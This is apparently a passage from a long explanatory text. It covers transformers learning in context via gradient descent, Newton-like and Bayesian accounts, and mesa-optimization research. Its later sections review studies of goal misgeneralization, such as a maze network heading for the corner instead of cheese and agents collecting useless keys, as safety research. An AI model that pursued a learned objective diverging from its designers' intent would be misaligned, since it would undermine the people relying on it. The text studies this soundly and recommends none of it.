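Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can find this slope too. It starts from a guess and repeatedly changes w in the direction that reduces the loss:

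w ← w − (η/N) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ,

where η is the step size. With w = 0, the sum is −(2 + 8 + 2) = −12 and the average is −4. A step size of 0.25 therefore raises w to 1. The next two steps raise it to 1.5 and 1.75, so the predictions for x = 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25. Each step halves the remaining error, and the prediction approaches 6.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

When w is zero, the term w·xᵢ disappears from the first step, and the new slope is (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query x_q is then

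ŷ = η · (1/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q).

This is the step size times the average of the labels yᵢ, each weighted by its input's similarity to the query. If the inputs are vectors, the similarity is their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point in the same direction.

An attention head also adds up information from other tokens, weighted by how well they match. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used this resemblance to write down weights for a layer that performs exactly one gradient step. The layer uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, the function that normally turns the matching scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Each example is a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query token is (x_q, 0). The layer works as follows:

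1. The attention query and key both copy the x part of a token, so the score for an example is xᵢ · x_q.
2. The value is the example's label with its sign reversed, −yᵢ.
3. The layer multiplies the weighted sum by η/N and adds it to the y part of the token.

In the example, the scores are 3, 6 and −3. Multiplying them by the labels gives 6, 24 and 6, which average 12, and 0.25 × 12 = 3. The y part of the query token becomes −3, and the network reverses the sign when it outputs the answer.

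The reversed sign is useful because the layer updates the example tokens in the same way. It subtracts the new line's prediction from each example's label, leaving an error that a second layer with the same weights can then fit.

| After layer | y parts of the three examples | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2, −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5, −0.25 | 5.25 |

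The network changes the data rather than the slope w, so w never appears in the activations. The sum has to exclude the query token, because later layers would otherwise process its provisional answer as another example.

### Whether trained networks learn these weights

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find others. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) had already shown that a transformer trained on random regression problems with 20 input numbers performs about as well as least squares. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, enough for least squares to be exact, and 0.0006 with 40. A test prompt had almost no chance of resembling one from training, so the network couldn't have stored the answers. But many algorithms would give nearly the same answers, so this result does not identify the one the network uses.

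Von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights and outputs of a trained linear attention layer with those of a layer constructed to perform one step of gradient descent. They trained the single layer on regression problems with ten input numbers and ten examples, drawing a new problem each time. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple correction for scale, averaging its weights with the constructed layer's did not increase the error. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, with a smaller step, its error fell as it does in gradient descent, even though training had used the layer only once.

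Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because a step small enough for the first direction makes little progress in the second. The deeper networks closely matched a variant called GD++, which also shrinks the inputs at each layer, especially in the directions where they vary most. Matching a five-layer network required tuning ten numbers, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the error, so the evidence that deeper networks perform gradient descent comes mainly from their outputs. The match was also looser with softmax attention, which real language models use.

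The construction assumes that an input and its label share a token, but in most prompts one follows the other. When the researchers trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, it apparently used the first layer to copy each label to its input and the second to take one gradient step. They also showed that the layers between attention steps can turn inputs into more useful features. Attention can then fit a linear model to those features, which lets the network learn curves such as sine waves.

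### From regression to predicting sequences

These networks were trained only on regression prompts, which forced them to learn from examples, whereas language models are trained only to predict the next token. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) came closer to that setting by training networks to predict the next element in artificial sequences, where each element is a list of numbers. In the simplest case, each element is the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, plus a little noise. W stayed the same within a sequence but was chosen at random for each new one, so a network could predict well only by estimating W from the sequence so far.

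Two neighbouring elements can serve as an input and its label, so the sequence supplies its own regression problem. If Φ is the current estimate of W, the loss after t elements is

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{k+1} − Φ s_k‖²,

where the sum runs over the elements before s_t. The researchers used Hubinger and colleagues' term mesa-optimization for the process of reducing this loss inside the network.

A single layer of linear attention again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer network, replacing the 3,200 weights in each head with 16 numbers barely reduced accuracy, but the resulting formula was hard to interpret, so the researchers turned to probes. These predicted the next element more accurately from later layers and from longer sequences, as expected if each layer improved the estimate. Similar probes worked on full transformers with softmax attention. The error of a seven-layer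 transformer also closely followed that of seven steps of the proposed algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for best performance rather than to imitate the network.

They also compared this account with an older explanation of in-context learning based on induction heads. An induction head looks for earlier tokens that resemble the current one and predicts whatever came after them. When the elements are long lists of numbers, close matches are rare and this method works badly, whereas the error of least squares barely grows with the length of the lists. The trained transformers behaved more like least squares. But exact repetitions are common in ordinary text, so induction heads may be much more important there.

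Although the networks had been trained only on sequences, they could also use regression examples in a prompt. Their errors fell as the number of examples grew, but only after a brief initial rise, which researchers have also seen in language models. The rise occurs because the networks build their inner regression problem by pairing every element with the next one, so they also treat each label as an input and the next example's unrelated input as its label.

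### Layers with a built-in optimizer

If transformers spend several layers reducing a regression loss, a layer that minimizes the loss all at once should save them the trouble. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* tests this idea with a "mesa-layer". For each head, the layer finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σ ‖v_k − Φ k_k‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ),

where k_k and v_k are the attention key and value at position k, and the last term keeps Φ small. One mesa-layer predicted the linear sequences better than six layers of linear attention. The best model of all had one softmax layer, which can pair up neighbours, followed by one mesa-layer. This fits the hypothesis, but a layer that solves regression problems would probably help on such data whatever ordinary transformers do.

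Language is a more demanding test, but the original mesa-layer was slow to train because it had to process tokens one at a time. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced its solver with the conjugate gradient method, a standard way of solving linear equations in successive steps, which can handle many tokens in parallel. The largest model, with a billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, predicted text about as well on average as a transformer of the same size. It was better than the transformer at the beginning of a text and worse further on.

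| Test, one-billion-parameter models | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs a longer context | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Recalling information from the prompt | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Unscrambling words after 100 examples | 10.1% | 7.0% |

The gap in recall between MesaNet and transformers isn't evidence about whether transformers perform regression, because MesaNet has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer keeps the activations for every token.

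MesaNet can also adjust how much it computes. The researchers normally ran its solver for 30 steps, but when they let the solver stop once its answer was accurate enough, it took about nine steps on average and MesaNet predicted text equally well. Training determines which regression problems MesaNet solves, because it sets the keys, values and queries, but the engineers built in the solver, just as MuZero's designers built in its tree search. MesaNet's success is therefore little evidence that ordinary transformers learn such a solver.

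### What training provably produces

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves what a very simple network, one layer of linear attention, learns when trained to predict sequences. In these sequences, each coordinate of an element is multiplied at every step by its own fixed complex number of size 1, which changes its direction but not its size. If the coordinates of the first element are independent and average zero, and the weights start in a convenient pattern, the trained layer predicts the next element by taking exactly one gradient step on the least-squares loss.

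Zheng and colleagues also proved that this step is often not enough. If the starting values come from a normal distribution, the layer's predictions are on average only one fifth of the correct values, however long the sequence is. The reason is that in a long sequence, one gradient step predicts the correct value multiplied by c·x², where x is the size of the coordinate and c is the learned step size. No single c can make this factor equal to 1 for coordinates of different sizes. Training settles on the compromise that minimizes the squared error,

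c = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶] = 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²),

where E stands for an average and σ² is the variance of the starting values. Since x² averages σ², the factor averages 1/5. The layer succeeds when all non-zero coordinates have the same size, for example when each sequence starts with a single non-zero entry of fixed size. Networks with more layers can take more steps, so they need not have this limit.

When every sequence starts with the same list of ones, training generally does not produce plain gradient descent, and in simulations the result looked more like preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before each step. In the three-point example, the average squared input is 2, so dividing the gradient by 2 and taking one full step changes w from 0 to 2 and makes the prediction exactly 6. When each input has several numbers, the ideal rescaling uses the inverse of the covariance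 matrix, a table of how those numbers vary together.

A network with fixed weights can't store the right matrix for every prompt, but it can store one that suits a typical prompt and take several steps to correct the difference. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, proved that this is the best strategy for a looped transformer, which applies the same layer several times and so has to learn the step only once. Their result covers linear attention with weights of a restricted form and prompts with many examples. They also proved that training gets close to this solution when the input numbers are independent and have equal variance.

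Other theoretical results show where the simple construction breaks down:

- In a language model, a token can use only the examples before it. In the three-point example, the network could correct the first label using the first point alone. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, explains that the construction then amounts to online gradient descent with a step size that doesn't shrink, which may never reach the best solution.
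- *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) found that a trained linear attention layer copes with new tasks and unusual queries, but does badly when the inputs in the prompt follow a different distribution from those in training. We would expect this from a network whose rescaling is fixed.
- If the slopes in training cluster around 2, a good learner should start its estimate at 2 instead of 0. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) proved that linear attention alone can't fully exploit such a shared tendency, and that adding the layers that process each token separately reduces the resulting error.

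### The objection from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that most of this work shows that some transformer weights perform gradient descent, but not that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Researchers trained the regression networks on the same kind of prompt they later tested them on, whereas language models acquire in-context learning without such training.

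Shen and colleagues also find the constructed weights unrealistic. In a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, the constructed key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it looks, because matrices for the same computation would have few zeros if the network stored its activations in rotated coordinates, and nothing in training particularly favors keeping inputs and labels in separate entries. A more serious problem is that the construction divides by the number of examples, which varies between prompts while the weights stay fixed.

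Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result regardless of their order, but reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer considerably. Online gradient descent, which uses the examples one at a time, does depend on order, so they also tested online variants. LLaMA-7B was still more sensitive to order when it learned from a prompt than when they trained it with these methods.

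They also compared the two kinds of learning on four text-classification tasks. LLaMA-7B either received up to eight examples in its prompt or was trained on the same examples in the ordinary way. Some training runs changed all the weights, and others changed only the value weights of one layer. The researchers then compared the ten most likely tokens from each version of the model. These lists overlapped less between prompting and training than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Training also used examples much less efficiently. On news articles, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

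These experiments are good evidence that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to training the model on the prompt. They are weaker evidence against the hypothesis that a few attention layers take gradient steps on a small model stored in the activations. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might hold such a model, and they describe the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis.

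### A faster algorithm than gradient descent

Even for regression, gradient descent may be the wrong algorithm. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers are closer to the iterative Newton method. This is a second-order method, meaning that it also takes into account how the gradient itself changes. It improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ by the rule

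M ← 2M − M S M,

and then calculates the slope as M Σ xᵢyᵢ. In the three-point example, S is 6 and Σ xᵢyᵢ is 12. If M starts at 1/12, the slope starts at 1, where gradient descent was after one step.

| Further steps | Gradient descent, prediction | Iterative Newton, prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

Gradient descent halves the error each time, while Newton's method squares the error as a fraction of the answer: 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256.

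Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on regression and fitted a separate output step to each layer, much like the tuned lens, to measure the quality of the prediction at that point. Each middle layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton iterations, and some layers improved it as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The transformers also did well when the inputs varied far more in some directions than in others. This variation slows gradient descent badly but has little effect on Newton's method.

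The gap between the two accounts has since narrowed. GD++ and the later sequence-prediction algorithm already go beyond plain gradient descent by transforming the inputs to speed up convergence. Fu and colleagues note that a variant of gradient descent later found by Vladymyrov and colleagues can imitate iterative Newton by approximating the inverse indirectly, and they think this supports their own account. The evidence for both accounts comes largely from error rates, which can't distinguish between algorithms that converge equally fast. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts categories instead of numbers. This result doesn't establish what transformers learn to do in training.

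### An algorithm or a good approximation

More recent work questions whether ordinary transformers carry out any of these algorithms faithfully. Gradient descent becomes more accurate with every step until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, 2025) found that transformers improve quickly as the first layers are added but then level off, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Their best squared error was about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times larger than the error gradient descent eventually reaches. One reason is that gradient descent depends on multiplication, and the researchers proved that a single layer of softmax attention can't multiply two inputs exactly. With a special training method, they got linear attention to perform gradient steps to nearly full precision.

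Low precision alone would be compatible with a rough version of gradient descent, so tests on unfamiliar inputs are more informative. But even a network that performs gradient descent perfectly can fail some of these tests. If the three inputs in the example were three times as large, a step size of 0.25 would be far too big, and the network's first prediction for x = 3 would be 27 and its second −67.5.

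If every label is multiplied by ten, gradient descent starting from zero also multiplies its prediction by ten, so its squared error grows by a factor of 100. When Liu and colleagues made this change, the squared error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of about 10⁸. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports failures when labels are rescaled, in a case where classical methods generalize exactly. The single linear attention layer in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* passed this kind of test, so the gradient descent account fits that simplified network much better than it fits standard transformers.

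Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, reject the claim that transformers learn the least-squares algorithm. According to the summary of their evidence in *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), the networks fail when the distribution of prompts changes, and their behaviour correlates with statistical patterns in the training data called spectral signatures. *The Illusion of Replacement* considers this consistent with memorization. That may be too strong, because the networks do solve a vast number of new problems from the familiar distribution. A procedure that works only within the range of its training data would explain both this success and the failure on other distributions.

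### The Bayesian account

Another explanation is that the examples help a model recognise a task it already knows. On this view, training gives the model a range of possible tasks, and the prompt is evidence about which one is present:

p(y | x, prompt) = Σ p(y | x, task) · p(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over the tasks. If every line in training had a slope of either 2 or 5, the single example (1, 2) would be enough to identify the slope as 2, and the best prediction for x = 3 would be 6. One gradient step from zero on the same example, with a step size of 0.25, would predict only 1.5.

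This fits the translation example. A model can infer from two pairs of words that the task is translation into French, but it can't learn the French for "house" from them. The same idea could also explain why LLaMA-7B learned more from eight examples in a prompt than from training on them, and Shen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

The Bayesian account need not conflict with gradient descent, because it specifies which answer is best given the evidence, not how a network computes it. If slopes are normally distributed around zero and the labels are noisy, the best estimate is a least-squares solution pulled slightly towards zero. Gradient descent can find that solution, which is why the 2023 work on sequence prediction describes its algorithm in Bayesian terms.

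The accounts do differ when training includes only a limited set of tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares networks with two ideal predictors: a memorizing predictor, which considers only the tasks seen in training, and a generalizing predictor, which considers the whole family those tasks came from. For a given number of training tasks, a network that trains for long enough shifts from resembling the generalizing predictor to resembling the memorizing one. The algorithm researchers find may therefore depend on the training data and on how long the network has trained. *Beyond the Black Box* (January 2026) still describes the mechanism of in-context learning in language models as an open question.

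### What is being optimized

In the worked example, the network improves an implicit estimate of a line, and the criterion is the squared error on the examples in the prompt. This error falls from 4 to 1, 0.25 and about 0.06 over three layers. The training objective instead measures the error in the answer to the query, averaged over many prompts.

Von Oswald and colleagues call this process mesa-optimization because training by gradient descent has produced a network that runs its own gradient descent, on a loss that depends on its input. They present it as a concrete toy model of what Hubinger and colleagues had described in theory. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer when it adjusts a network's weights, so it would be odd not to count the same procedure as one when it adjusts activations.

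The term can still mislead readers, especially those who associate it with systems that pursue goals. The network has a single estimate at each layer and changes it by a fixed rule, rather than generating several candidate lines and choosing the best one. It also doesn't choose among actions or predict their consequences, so it isn't planning in Bush and colleagues' sense. It outputs a predicted number, and whether an inner loss of this kind could amount to a goal about the world is a separate question.

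It is also debatable whether the objective is "explicitly represented", as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The activations contain the error on each example, but no layer squares these errors and adds them up. The network also does not check its answer. If someone changed the running prediction from 4.5 to 10 after the second layer, the third layer would still add 0.75 and the output would be 10.75, because the update to the query in the attention construction depends only on the errors stored with the examples. Flint's program for finding the square root of 2 recovers from such a change because each step depends on the current value of x.

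In-context learning comes closer to choosing among outputs when the prompt contains scores. Language models can improve an answer when they see earlier attempts with a score for each. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, constructed attention weights that combine such attempts in proportion to their scores, much as a basic reinforcement learning method does when it updates a policy. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. In real language models, attention to an attempt correlated strongly with its score, and the outputs shifted towards the better attempts, but a model that had only learned to imitate highly rated examples would behave the same way.

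The inner loss can also differ from what a task requires. The sequence-prediction networks' errors on regression prompts rose at first because the networks were reducing a loss that suited their training sequences rather than the new task.

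## What learned planning implies about goals

Much of the interest in learned planning comes from an argument that a network that plans may also have a goal of its own. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, gives a recent version: if training produces a mesa-optimizer, its objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data, and may differ elsewhere. The book compares this to evolution, which "optimized" people for having offspring, although people act for pleasure, love and curiosity.

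Goal misgeneralization occurs when a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. The argument that planning could lead to it has five premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network plans | Future actions in its activations affect the present one, and it revises them when they would turn out badly |
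| Planning needs a criterion for selecting plans | Two workable plans are present, and researchers can predict which one wins |
| The network represents the criterion somewhere, and the criterion is stable | The same part of the network determines what counts as a good plan across many inputs |
| The criterion governs behaviour in new situations | Researchers change the criterion alone, and plans re-form around the new target, even on unfamiliar boards |
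| The criterion can differ from the training reward | The criterion and the reward favour different plans, and the network follows the criterion |

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the Sokoban network, which forms routes, acts on them and drops those that run into walls. Researchers have also come closest to finding a criterion in this network.

### What the Sokoban network selects for

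A planner needs some way to choose a plan, but this can be very simple. For instance, the planner might accept the first route that reaches a target, without ranking routes.

In *Interpreting learned search*, a version of their weight analysis, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compare the Sokoban network's path channels to a Q function. In reinforcement learning, a Q function estimates the return from taking a given action in a given situation. The comparison is based on the positive and negative values that spread along routes and determine which one remains.

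To test whether the negative values cause the network to drop plans, the researchers searched 512 levels for moments when a planned move lost more than half its activity next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

A Q function that matched the training reward would subtract 0.1 for every step, so a longer route to the same target would have a lower value. The path channels do not encode this penalty. The network usually takes short routes anyway, because they tend to connect to the target first.

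Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to make the network choose a longer route. They built a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They wrote all but two squares of each route into the network's hidden state. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation and suppressed the other. When they left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, the network chose the short route. They conclude that the network favours the valid plan that is closest to completion, whatever its total length.

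The experiment used a single level and started the network from a state it would probably not have reached by itself, so we can infer little from it about how often the network takes unnecessarily long routes in ordinary play. But it is good evidence for the selection rule, because the researchers used the rule to produce a choice that scores worse under the training reward.

The network does estimate its future reward elsewhere. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, its value output probably counts the active squares in the path channels, so it can take the length of a plan into account. But the network calculates this value after it has formed the plan, and it apparently does not use this estimate of the training reward to choose between routes.

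This makes it hard to say what the network's objective is. The path channels alone suggest that it does not favour routes by length, the whole selection process suggests that it favours whichever route connects first, and its behaviour on ordinary levels suggests that it favours short routes. These descriptions agree on most levels, so the researchers needed such an artificial level to separate them.

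### The mesa-optimizer claim

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their work settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. They point out that no examples were known when Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea. Transformers that reduce a regression loss on their prompts came later, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not consider these agentic. The Sokoban network acts in an environment, plans its actions and selects plans by a learned value that differs from the reward. There are several objections to this strong claim.

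The researchers themselves say that the difference from the reward is harmless. In the level with two routes, the longer one takes six extra pushes, which lowers the reward by 0.6 points plus the penalty for any extra walking, while finishing a level earns 10. The network still puts boxes on targets, as its designers intended. This doesn't refute the claim that a mesa-optimizer exists, because a mesa-objective can differ from the training objective in harmless ways. But the difference may not be in the goal at all. A navigation program that ignores traffic will sometimes choose a slow road because its method is imperfect, even though its goal is a fast journey. The Sokoban network's indifference to length could also be a flaw in its method.

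Giving the network more time would not necessarily show which description is right. A network with a good criterion but too little time should find the shorter route if it runs for longer. But the Sokoban network suppresses the alternative once it has settled on a route, so it may keep the longer route even with more time and a criterion that favors the shorter one.

A second objection is that the Sokoban network may not represent its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The network has channels that mark the targets, but its preference among routes comes from the strength of the connections between channels and the speed at which routes grow. Researchers know of no single number they could change to make it prefer long routes. The criterion for choosing routes is stable in the sense that the weights are the same on every board, but it is not a separate part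 of the network.

A network can also plan towards marked targets without maximizing a utility function, which ranks every outcome on a single consistent scale. The network may have nothing like a preference between outcomes that never came up in training. Even within Sokoban, in rare cases it swaps boxes on a target in an endless loop. Every step reduces its reward, so these loops are hard to reconcile with a planner that consistently applies one ranking of outcomes.

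*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* makes a weaker claim about a simpler network from the same line of research. That network can connect any two marked points in a maze, so the post calls it "technically a learned optimizer". But it can pursue only a very limited range of goals, and the post concludes that it is not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban network does richer planning, but its goals are also narrow, limited to the targets on the board.

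### A network drawn to two places

The Sokoban experiments did not separate the intended target from something else that usually appeared alongside it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that another team had tested with the two separated. That team had trained the network to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, for a reward of 10 points. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the team later put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the corner, and in a few mazes reached neither.

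Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at a decision point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. The network's choice was not random, because a simple statistical model predicted it with 82.4% accuracy from three measurements: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese.

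The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after controlling for the number of steps. This would be odd for a planner that only minimized the length of its route, because the walls determine how far it has to walk. Mini and colleagues suggest that nearby cheese activates cheese-seeking, and conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. They found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in areas of different sizes.

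Neither attraction fully solves the training task on its own. The corner area contained up to 25 squares, so a network that only went to the corner would often have missed the cheese. An attraction to the corner could bring the network close, and an attraction to nearby cheese could then take it the remaining distance. Training rewarded the combination, and the two attractions led to different places only when the cheese was moved out of the corner area.

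This complicates the premise that a network has one stable criterion. The maze network may follow a stable rule for weighing the two attractions, but it would be wrong to describe it as having a single goal. Mini and colleagues also do not claim that the network plans, so their results are evidence about goal-like behaviour but do not establish the first premise.

### Moving the target inside the network

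About halfway through the maze network, Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred action changed at the point where it had to choose a route. Across 200 mazes, the preferred action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's location.

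The researchers then set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, at a position corresponding to a chosen square. The network often went towards that square instead of the real cheese, but the method worked less well for squares far from the usual path to the top right corner. The researchers measured success by the average probability per step of following the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

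*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer appeared to indicate a direction to move. These directions led to the cheese when it was in the corner area, but often led to the top right instead when it was elsewhere. The failure may therefore come from a limited set of channels.

These experiments come close to what the fourth premise requires, but the edit may have changed only where the network registers cheese and left its tendency to seek cheese the same. Someone who hears that a shop has moved will likewise walk to the new address without wanting anything new.

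Mini and colleagues' other experiments do not remove this doubt. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. If the vector controlled how strongly the network sought cheese, we might expect adding it to strengthen cheese-seeking, but it did not. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner increased the network's attraction to that corner, but subtracting it did not reduce the attraction.

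A better test would change only which object the network pursues, without moving any of the objects. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, comes closer to this. The thesis uses a game called Heist, in which an agent collects a blue key, a green key and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem.

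The researcher put the three keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze and removed the locks. The agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. In most runs the agent still reached one of the objects, so the edits had changed its target without destroying its ability to navigate.

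Activations are strongly negative around objects the agent still has to collect, and rise towards zero as it collects them. According to the thesis, adding a constant may therefore make the network register a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key and the green one is next. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads to the red key.

The thesis also describes a gentler intervention, in which the researcher set the activations in three arms to zero, a value within the normal range. The agent then always went to the remaining arm. But this test has the same limitation, because the agent may no longer have registered anything worth collecting in the other three.

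Networks this small may have no clear boundary between goals and information about the world. The Heist agent also used the same channels to respond to every object, at different strengths, so a search for a separate part of the network containing a "blue key goal" would have failed. The results come from one small network, mostly at a single point in training, and larger networks may separate goals from information more clearly.

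### When a means outlives its purpose

The Heist agent's preference for the blue key supports the fifth premise, because that preference no longer matched what the training reward favoured. In training, the keys were useful because they opened the way to the gem. With the locks gone, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still went for the keys, as if they were an end in themselves. However, a habit of collecting the keys in order would explain this behaviour as well as a goal would.

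In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave it a grid as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the suboptimal moves were towards the key.

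In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. The key made the model more likely to take that path, but this is weak evidence of a goal. Taking the path with the key added no steps if the model followed it correctly, and a model whose training text often mentions keys and doors may simply treat a key as relevant.

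Arghal and colleagues note that there is no established way to attribute goals to agents. Behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent may pursue a goal but lack the ability to reach it, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal. The researchers therefore also trained probes on the model's activations. With these they recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may be sensible on the model's inaccurate map, so probing helps to separate errors about the world from differences in goals. But decoding the goal's position doesn't show why the model moves towards it.

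### Goals without search

A network may also consistently pursue an unintended target without planning. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a hypothetical lunar lander trained in a world where every landing pad is red. The lander learns a few rules, such as firing one thruster harder when there is red ground to the left, and never compares plans or scores outcomes. At a new site with blue pads and a red crater, it would steer competently into the crater.

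The essay calls this a switch-case agent, which recognises what kind of situation it is in and runs the matching routine. Such agents could be very capable if the routines were complex. Some routines might even search, for example for the fastest route to Paris. The fault would then lie in the rules that select the routine, not in the search criterion.

Hubinger replied in the comments that this is still optimization, with an objective that changes from one situation to another. Hubinger thought such objectives were quite natural and would be fairly easy to interpret, because the rules for switching between them are simple, but was more worried about objectives that change in response to the agent's own optimization, as seems to happen in people. The essay's author answered that anyone can invent an objective function to fit any agent, even a calculator. If the function is full of special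 cases, it explains no more than a list of the agent's rules would. A method for inspecting networks that assumes a single well-defined objective might then fail.

Results from the maze network partly support both sides. The model that used three distances made more than a third fewer errors than always predicting "cheese", so part of the switching follows a simple pattern. The rest is unexplained, and straight-line distance would be an odd part of an objective.

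Hubinger also doubted that an agent could become robust enough to pose a serious risk without optimization. This is probably the best reason to care whether a misdirected network plans. A lander that follows a few steering rules may reach the red crater on open ground but get stuck behind an unfamiliar obstacle, while one that plans could find a way around it. Planning makes a wrong target more dangerous, but ordinary learning can produce the wrong target.

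The criterion a network uses in planning may also not determine what the network does. Leela's middle layers sometimes find a winning chess move that its later layers discard. A researcher who found a criterion in one part of such a network would still have to show that it determines the final choice.

### How useful these networks are for safety

People who consider the Sokoban network valuable for safety research call it a model organism because, like a fruit fly in biology, it is simple enough to study in detail and might share important features with more complicated systems. In a talk about the work, Taufeeque and colleagues said they aim to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its "true goal" is. In their earlier paper, they argue that understanding how networks plan and represent objectives could help researchers detect, prevent or correct goal misgeneralization.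 Sokoban suits this purpose because its actions and goals are easy to observe, while it is often unclear what a language model's goal would be.

Jenner describes the chess work as interesting science that is only mildly useful for AI safety. Only about a fifth of Jenner's motivation was to find out whether search arises naturally in networks or to obtain a simple example of it. The usual safety argument concerns a search with a compact objective, stored in something like a "goal slot" that researchers could read or replace. Jenner did not expect to find a goal slot in Leela and still thinks it unlikely that one exists, although the project did not look for one directly. Leela could search using many chess-specific rules and have no representation of the aim of winning.

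Jenner also doubts that a vague understanding of a network's overall algorithm would be directly useful for safety. It might help researchers find the parts that matter, but probes could do that more easily.

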